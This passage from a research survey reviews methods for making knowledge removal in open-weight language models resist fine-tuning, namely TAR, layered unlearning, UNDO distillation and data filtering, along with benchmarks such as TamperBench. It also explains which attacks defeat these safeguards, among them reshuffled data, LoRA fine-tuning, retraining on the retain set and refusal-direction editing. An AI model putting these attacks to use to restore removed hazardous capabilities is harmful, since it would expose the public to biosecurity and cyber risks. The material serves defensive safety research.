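If a model resists the prompt attacks in a test, that is evidence that it will resist similar ones, because the success rates of prompt attacks correlate strongly. This evidence matters most when users can reach the model only through prompts. It is weaker if the testers used only fixed prompts, or if the removal method disrupts the search for better ones. Resistance to prompts is little evidence that the removal will survive fine-tuning. For example, RR lost only 5% of its effect to the best prompt but 91% to tampering.

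A failed test is more informative, provided the prompt didn't supply the answer, because fine-tuning will probably bring out the same knowledge.

Even proof that a model no longer contains the removed knowledge would not show how quickly fine-tuning could restore it. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) constructs cases in which the released weights contain no information about the removed data, but one step of fine-tuning restores the behavior. The speed of recovery depends on how the weights respond to training, which prompts cannot test. Developers who expect users to fine-tune a model therefore need to test it by fine-tuning it themselves before release. *TamperBench* (2026) provides a shared set of tests for this.

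## Methods that make removal last longer

Preventative steering and limiting how much the first tokens of an answer can change work only while the developer controls the later training. A developer who releases the weights has to make the removal durable beforehand. Researchers have tried training the model so that the removal withstands later training, copying the model's behavior into a partly reset network, and keeping the unwanted knowledge out of the model from the start.

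### Training against simulated attacks

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduced TAR, a method that simulates an attacker's fine-tuning during the developer's training. TAR begins with an ordinary unlearning step that pushes the activations of each token in hazardous text toward a fixed random vector. By itself, this step lowered Llama 3 8B's accuracy on biosecurity questions to 27.3%, but fine-tuning attacks raised it back to 61.6% on average.

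TAR then repeats a loop inside a loop:

1. The inner loop starts from the current weights θ and fine-tunes a copy on hazardous text for up to 64 steps, as an attacker would.
2. At several points along the way, TAR computes a loss that is low if the attacked copy still can't predict hazardous text.
3. TAR also computes a loss on ordinary text, using the weights from before the attack.
4. The outer loop discards the attacked copy and updates θ to lower both losses.

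If attack(θ) stands for the weights after the simulated attack, the outer loop minimizes

λ · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + L_retain(θ),

where the average E runs over simulated attacks and λ sets the weight of tamper resistance. The exact gradient of the first term would require differentiating through every step of the attack. TAR avoids this by treating the attack as a fixed shift in the weights, so it can apply the gradient measured at the attacked weights directly to θ.

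The choice of the tamper-resistance loss, L_TR, was crucial. Tamirisa and colleagues used a loss that rewards high entropy, meaning that the attacked model spreads its probability evenly over the whole vocabulary. This kept the attacker's prediction error high throughout the simulated attack. When the loss instead maximized that error directly, the error rose sharply in the first few steps and then fell again, so an attacker who kept training would still succeed.

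The procedure takes a lot of compute for an unlearning method. For hazardous knowledge, the outer loop ran on eight data-center GPUs for 750 steps, which implies up to 48,000 steps of simulated fine-tuning.

Tamirisa and colleagues tested the models with up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. The table compares TAR with RMU on Llama 3 8B. General knowledge means accuracy on the MMLU subjects unrelated to the removed material. The original model scored 67% to 68% on those subjects.

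| Subject and method | Original | After removal | Average after attacks | Retained effect | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity, RMU | 70.5% | 31.2% | 64.9% | 0.14 | 65.8% |
| Biosecurity, TAR | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 0.83 | 54.7% |
| Chemical security, RMU | 47.8% | 27.5% | 46.0% | 0.09 | 67.6% |
| Chemical security, TAR | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 1.07 | 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity, RMU | 46.4% | 29.5% | 42.2% | 0.25 | 66.8% |
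| Cybersecurity, TAR | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 0.78 | 60.7% |

TAR's retained effects are far higher, but the biosecurity version lost 30% of the model's margin over chance on general knowledge. Lowering λ from 4 to 1 reduced this loss, keeping the general knowledge score at 62.5%, and the retained effect was still 0.74.

Some of the protection comes from attacks damaging the model's general abilities. When biosecurity accuracy stayed low after an attack, general accuracy was low too. In one variant without the initial unlearning step, the attacks lowered biosecurity accuracy from 47.3% to 35.5%. Tamirisa and colleagues consider this damage acceptable because an attacker has to keep the model useful, but they note that it could also hurt harmless users whose data include some of the forgotten material. By contrast, fine-tuning on economics texts without this material raised economics accuracy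 by five points and left biosecurity accuracy at 30.1%, though this training used a tenth of the learning rate of a typical attack.

TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals. After fine-tuning attacks, jailbreak prompts succeeded 63.9% of the time against the TAR model (the paper's text gives 61.7%) and 72.5% of the time against the ordinary chat model. TAR also lowered the model's conversation quality score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

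### Small changes that overturned the result

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, reran attacks on TAR and RepNoise, two of the methods that Che and colleagues tested. They used the published models and, at first, the original code. Their only change was to shuffle the fine-tuning data.

The TAR paper reported that two of three attacks failed completely and that the third raised biosecurity accuracy to about 45%. Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times, with the training data in a different order each time. The reported figures fell within their range of results, but every attack raised accuracy above 60% in at least one run, close to the original model's accuracy. Against RepNoise, the most successful of five attack runs made the model about as harmful as the undefended one at two of the three learning rates. An attacker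 could therefore break either defense by repeating the attack a few times.

Other small changes in training and testing also affected the results. Fine-tuning with a widely used training program recovered the removed behavior more consistently than fine-tuning with the defenders' own code. An early TAR model scored near chance on the standard biosecurity test but above 45% when the researchers put the questions in the model's usual chat format and graded its written answers. A later version fixed that weakness but became overly sensitive to harmless biology questions.

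Qi and colleagues also examined the attacks that TAR stopped. In those runs, the gradients were very large during the first few steps and the training loss rose sharply, which probably damaged the model. In runs that avoided this spike, the loss fell smoothly and most of the removed knowledge came back. TAR may therefore depend on making the start of fine-tuning unstable, which an attacker can look for and fix.

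Neither TAR nor RepNoise erased what it was meant to erase. Fine-tuning the TAR model only on its retain set, biology text whose content the model was supposed to keep, restored much of its biosecurity accuracy. Łucki and colleagues found the same for an RMU model. For RepNoise, fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples was enough to bring back much of the harmful behavior.

Finally, Qi and colleagues object to averaging results across attacks. The first version of the TAR paper reported a mean over 28 attacks, 20 of which were variations on fine-tuning with the same dataset. LoRA fine-tuning defeated TAR, but only two of the 28 attacks used LoRA, so the mean barely reflected this weakness, even though an attacker needs only one success. They suggest claims more like the rating on a burglar-resistant safe, which certifies that the safe will withstand an expert with common tools for 15 minutes.

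Tamirisa and colleagues traced two of the problems to errors. Their ordinary training data had contained hazardous material, which explained the weakness to chat-formatted questions. A software library had also overridden their random seeds, so the data orders in their tests had already occurred in TAR's training. After correcting both errors, they found consistent protection for 500 steps and variable protection at 1,000, while protection against LoRA remained uneven. In the first version, they had claimed resistance for up to 5,000 steps. The corrected result is compatible with that of Qi and colleagues, whose attacks ran for 1,000 steps.

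Simulating a known attack during training can make removal more resistant to it. After one kind of attack broke earlier versions of TAR, Tamirisa and colleagues added it to the method's inner loop, and the accuracy that the attack recovered fell from 58.7% to 29.7%. The result also suggests that a developer has to guess in advance which attacks to simulate.

### Unlearning in layers

In *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) build on Deeb and Roger's finding that training on some forgotten facts brings back others. They suspect that ordinary unlearning creates a single "inhibitor" that suppresses the whole forget set. Training on any part of the set would then remove the inhibitor and restore all the facts.

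Layered unlearning tries to create several inhibitors. The developer divides the forget set into parts and unlearns them in stages, while deliberately preserving the parts whose turn has not come. With three parts, the stages are:

| Stage | Unlearn | Preserve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B, C and ordinary knowledge |
| 2 | A and B | C and ordinary knowledge |
| 3 | A, B and C | Ordinary knowledge |

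In stage 1, the model has to suppress A without suppressing B or C, so it needs an inhibitor specific to A. Later training on B should remove the inhibitors from stages 2 and 3, which cover B. C then comes back, because only the stage 3 inhibitor covered it, but the stage 1 inhibitor still suppresses A.

Qian and colleagues first tested this on two toy problems, each with two parts. In one, a classifier learned to recognize clusters of points on a plane and then unlearned clusters A and B. In the other, a one-layer transformer learned which of three letters tends to follow each letter.

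| Test | Original accuracy | After ordinary unlearning and retraining | After layered unlearning and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points: retrain on B, test on A | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.30 |
| Points: retrain on A, test on B | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Letters: retrain on B, test on A | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Letters: retrain on A, test on B | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.53 |

Unlearning had lowered accuracy to about 0.01 in the first problem and 0.33 in the second. For the points, the retained effect on A rose from 0.07 to 0.71, but there was no gain for B, which is consistent with the inhibitor theory. For the letters, the protection worked in both directions, and Qian and colleagues don't fully explain why.

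They then applied the method to Zephyr-7B, using hazardous knowledge, exam questions and dates of historical events. Layered RMU resisted retraining in only one direction. Retraining on B restored C but not A, while retraining on A could recover more of the rest. Layering also made SimNPO more resistant to retraining, and this effect was weaker but more even in both directions.

The researchers recovered more accuracy when they retrained on ordinary text instead of multiple-choice questions. The difference was 5% on average for plain RMU, and 10% for layered RMU when they trained on later parts and tested on earlier ones. Retraining only on multiple-choice questions would have overstated how well the removal lasted.

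Layering protects against an attacker who has some of the forgotten material and wants the rest. It offers little protection against an attacker who already has texts on part A, the most protected part. A developer could put the most dangerous knowledge in part A, since texts about it are presumably the hardest to find. Layering requires one round of unlearning per part, which takes much less computation than TAR's simulated attacks.

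### Defenses under a common test

The dispute over TAR showed how much test results depend on the tester's choices. *TamperBench*, published in August 2026, applies the same procedure to every model. It covers 21 open-weight models, most with 8 billion weights or fewer, and nine kinds of tampering. For each model and kind of tampering, an automated search tries 40 configurations (360 per model) and keeps the most harmful result.

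The result counts only if the model loses no more than 10% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Without this limit, the search can find models that comply with every request but have little knowledge left. In a search without the limit, Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score fell from 59% to 18%. A separate grading model scores answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for compliance, detail and plausibility.

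Every model had a worst-case score above 0.74. Five were versions of Llama 3 8B that other researchers had trained to resist attacks. The undefended model reached 0.88, and a version trained with contrastive representation learning, a method related to representation rerouting, reached 0.87. The TAR version did best, with a worst-case score 0.12 below the undefended model's. But it scored about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. About 0.08 of that gap came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers.

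The 10% limit doesn't correct for this damage because it is relative to each model's own starting point. The TAR model knows much less, so a score of about 0.76 may overstate what an attacker gains from its harmful answers. TAR's apparent benefit may equally be mostly lost ability, since detailed and plausible answers score higher.

The researchers also rebuilt seven defenses and applied each to three models. TAR lowered the average harmfulness score under malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. Two defenses cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to between 0.07 and 0.09 but still left average harmfulness at 0.70 or above. Preliminary tests suggest that larger models aren't more resistant, since one attack raised Llama 3 70B's harmfulness score to 0.93.

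The defenses did better against a short, weak attack in which only 2% of the data were harmful. After tuning, a defense called Booster lowered the resulting score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Every defense in that comparison failed against the full-strength attack, with scores of at least 0.82. Training against attacks may therefore protect a model from careless users whose data contain a few harmful examples, even if it doesn't stop determined attackers. Qi and colleagues had argued that such limited protection is worth having as long as developers describe it accurately.

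*TamperBench* picks each worst case using the same kind of score it reports, which probably inflates the figures a little. Its experiments also measure only whether models refuse, so they don't show how well unlearning or filtering suppresses knowledge or keeps it out of a model.

### Copying behavior into a damaged network

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested whether removing a capability perfectly from a model's outputs is enough to make the removal last. They trained a small model (100 million weights) on English and Korean text, and a comparison model on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to reproduce the English-only model's predictions in both languages until the two models agreed almost exactly. When they fine-tuned both models on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster.

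A third network also learned to imitate the English-only model, but started from random weights. It matched that model's behavior as closely as the earlier imitator had, but learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did. Two networks with the same behavior can therefore relearn at very different speeds, depending on their starting weights. The result was the same for arithmetic, where the skills to forget were multiplication and division.

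Distillation trains one network, the student, to reproduce the predictions of another, the teacher. It probably does not pass on hidden knowledge because the student receives only the teacher's output probabilities. If unlearning has made the teacher's predictions on Korean text uninformative, the student cannot learn to read Korean from them, even if the teacher's weights still contain the knowledge. Fine-tuning can uncover that knowledge in the teacher, but not in a student that started from random weights, because the student never had it.

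Distilling an unlearned teacher into a student works only as well as the unlearning does. In the arithmetic test, a teacher unlearned with RMU still solved 6.8% of the problems it was supposed to forget and only 62% of those it was supposed to keep. A teacher trained to give uncertain answers on the forgotten skills solved 1.3% of the first group and 80% of the second, and its student was more resistant to relearning.

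Starting again from random weights is nearly as expensive as pretraining, so Lee and colleagues developed a cheaper version, UNDO. It has three steps:

1. Unlearn: apply an ordinary unlearning method, which produces the teacher.
2. Noise: copy the teacher and damage the copy's weights, which produces the student.
3. Distill: train the student on the teacher's predictions until it has regained at least 95% of the teacher's performance on what the model should keep, or until one pass through the pretraining data is complete.

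The second step computes

θ_student = (1 − α) · θ_teacher + α · β · N,

where N is random noise of the kind used to start a new network, α sets how much of the teacher's weights to discard, and β scales the noise. Suppose a weight is 0.5, the noise value is 0.2, α is 0.6 and β is 0.1. The new weight is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.212. Most of the change comes from shrinking the old weight. In most of their tests the amount of noise mattered little, so the important thing seems to be damaging the whole network and making it rebuild.

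Larger values of α made the student more resistant to relearning but increased the computation needed to repair it. For Korean, resistance increased roughly in proportion to that computation, and even α = 0.2 helped noticeably. For arithmetic, the benefit was clear only when α was about 0.55 or higher. This fits Siddiqui and colleagues' finding that knowledge returns less easily in image networks when unlearning moves the weights further from their starting values.

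At its strongest, UNDO made a model as resistant to later fine-tuning as one retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the computation. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires a decision about every document.

The saving in computation may be smaller than it looks. Lee and colleagues measured it in training steps, but each distillation step also requires running the teacher forward, which usually takes about a third of the computation of a full training step. If their count leaves this out, the method would take about 80% to 107% of the computation needed for retraining, and its main advantage would be needing fewer labels. Developers who already distill their models to make them cheaper to run could add the unlearning step with little extra computation.

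The evidence on hazardous knowledge is weaker. On Gemma 2 2B, UNDO with α = 0.25 slowed the return of biosecurity and cybersecurity knowledge under seven kinds of attack. But it lowered MMLU by nearly 5% on average, and other methods achieved similar combinations of durability and general knowledge. Lee and colleagues attribute the weaker results to too little distillation, since they used 0.015% as much data as the original pretraining corpus. That explanation is plausible but untested. Korean and multiplication are also easier to separate from a model's other abilities than pathogen biology is from medicine.

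### Leaving the knowledge out

O'Brien and colleagues avoided the problem of hidden knowledge by filtering the pretraining data. Their filter first searches for terms from a list that a language model compiled from 24,453 papers on dangerous biology. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, which make up more than 90% of the data, pass without further checks. In the full version, a small classifier then selects which of the remaining documents to remove. Running the classifier took 0.83% as much computation as training the model.

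Several models with 6.9 billion weights were trained on 550 billion tokens each. The strictest filter skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, which was 8.4% of the main pretraining data. A milder filter used the classifier in the final phase of training and removed about 5% of the documents in that phase. Filtering caused no visible loss of ability outside biology.

A model could score 46% on the standard biosecurity questions without knowing any biology, simply by choosing the longest answer. To measure the effect of filtering more accurately, O'Brien and colleagues kept only the 868 questions that three other models couldn't answer from the options alone. In a second test of 1,076 questions, they scored each possible answer separately, so the model never saw the options together. The filtered models performed at chance on this second test.

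The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the material the filter had removed. Earlier methods applied after pretraining had failed within several hundred steps. Because the fine-tuning data contained the missing knowledge, the test measures how much training a model needs to learn that knowledge, rather than how much it had retained. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models on Wikipedia text instead, the scores did not change.

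The attack results are averages over four runs with a single learning rate, a much narrower search than the one in *TamperBench*. A better attack would probably teach the model the material faster, but it couldn't restore the knowledge by undoing suppression, which is how the attacks on TAR and RepNoise seem to have succeeded.

The comparison method was circuit breaking, also called representation rerouting (RR). It did slightly better than filtering on multiple-choice questions before any tampering, but fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid it.

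Filtering has a different weakness: the model can still use hazardous information supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and gave the models the relevant summary with each question. The filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model prevented this, because circuit breaking disrupts the processing of hazardous text whatever its source. The combination also resisted solved examples in the prompt and disturbances of the activations better than filtering alone. The combination and every other defense they tested failed when the researchers fine-tuned the model and then supplied the summaries.

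How much this weakness matters depends on what the attacker can find. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can look up the dangerous text for the model could also read it directly. A company that serves a model itself could even use the weakness to its advantage, by giving trusted biologists access to a database while everyone else uses the model without it.

The researchers also tried teaching the filtered models false biology from altered versions of the papers. This slowed relearning slightly at best and often raised the models' scores. They suspect that the false texts still taught the models enough about the subject to guess well.

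The models were weak by current standards. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered model reached 50% on the standard biosecurity questions, and they didn't turn any of the models into chat assistants. A larger model learns more from each document, so it might need a stricter filter. It might also infer the removed facts from the harmless texts that remain.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) notes that the results of data filtering vary between projects. Filters that remove a whole field of science have worked, while one aimed at niche scientific topics did not. Another study found that filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. Developers rarely publish how much data they removed, so outsiders can't easily tell why one filter works and another fails.

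Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, is an alternative to discarding the data. The developer trains on all the data but masks the gradients so that selected data change only selected parts of the network, and can then delete those parts. Ghosal and colleagues use a similar idea in their model, which has separate neurons for each source. Like filtering, gradient routing has to be done while the model is learning the material.

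### The attacker's bill

Each of O'Brien and colleagues' 10,000-step attacks took about 17 hours on two GPUs. That is about $100 at an assumed rental price of $3 per GPU-hour, so a few thousand steps would cost tens of dollars. The researchers also consider extra steps a small obstacle, because anyone able to run 100 steps almost certainly has the skills and equipment to run thousands more.

Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model. On this view, a defense can only make harmful fine-tuning harder, and the number of fine-tuning steps is a poor measure of how much harder.

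An attacker may have to spend much more on good data than on computation. The WMDP questions and their accompanying texts cost over $200,000 to produce, and they are only a proxy for dangerous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that collecting suitable data could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help, but they acknowledge that nobody has measured how the quality of such data affects the result of an attack.

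Filtering has an advantage that the number of fine-tuning steps doesn't measure, because an attacker must obtain the missing knowledge before teaching it to the model. If the knowledge is only suppressed, the attacker can use general biology texts or a handful of harmless examples, which cost almost nothing.

### Facts, skills and dispositions

Filtering pretraining data suits facts that appear in a small, recognizable share of documents, but it suits dispositions poorly. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies that filtered toxic or otherwise harmful text out of pretraining data and then gave the models safety training. These models did worse against some adversarial prompts than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues also tested models from one of the studies and found that filtering didn't consistently improve resistance to fine-tuning.

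Their explanation is that a model needs precise information to describe a laboratory technique, but not to be rude or to comply with a request. A few examples are enough to teach either behavior to a model that can already write. Another explanation, suggested in the two earlier studies, is that a model may need to have seen harmful behavior to recognize and avoid it. Both explanations are speculative, but the first agrees better with the biology results, where ignorance did help.

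Filtering is also hard when a harmful skill overlaps with a useful one. Defending a computer network requires much of the same knowledge as attacking one, so a filter strict enough to remove the ability to attack would also damage the ability to defend. UNDO might suit such cases better, because the developer can use examples to specify what to remove and what to keep. So far, however, it has been tested on skills with much clearer boundaries.

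Distillation could also fail if the teacher has only learned to refuse. Such a teacher may decline harmful requests in conversation but still predict hazardous text well in articles, and a student trained on those predictions would learn the content. To prevent this, unlearning would have to cover every kind of text in which the knowledge appears. Lee and colleagues did not test UNDO on a disposition.

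For dispositions, the only remaining method is training against attacks, which has the weakest record. It can in principle target any behavior that the developer can score, including refusal, but TAR protected knowledge far better than refusals even in its own paper, and *TamperBench* found no defense that reliably kept models refusing. Attackers can also use methods other than fine-tuning. Kuo and colleagues got past TAR by editing the refusal direction out of the weights, and *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues that users who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or activations with far fewer resources than training it requires.
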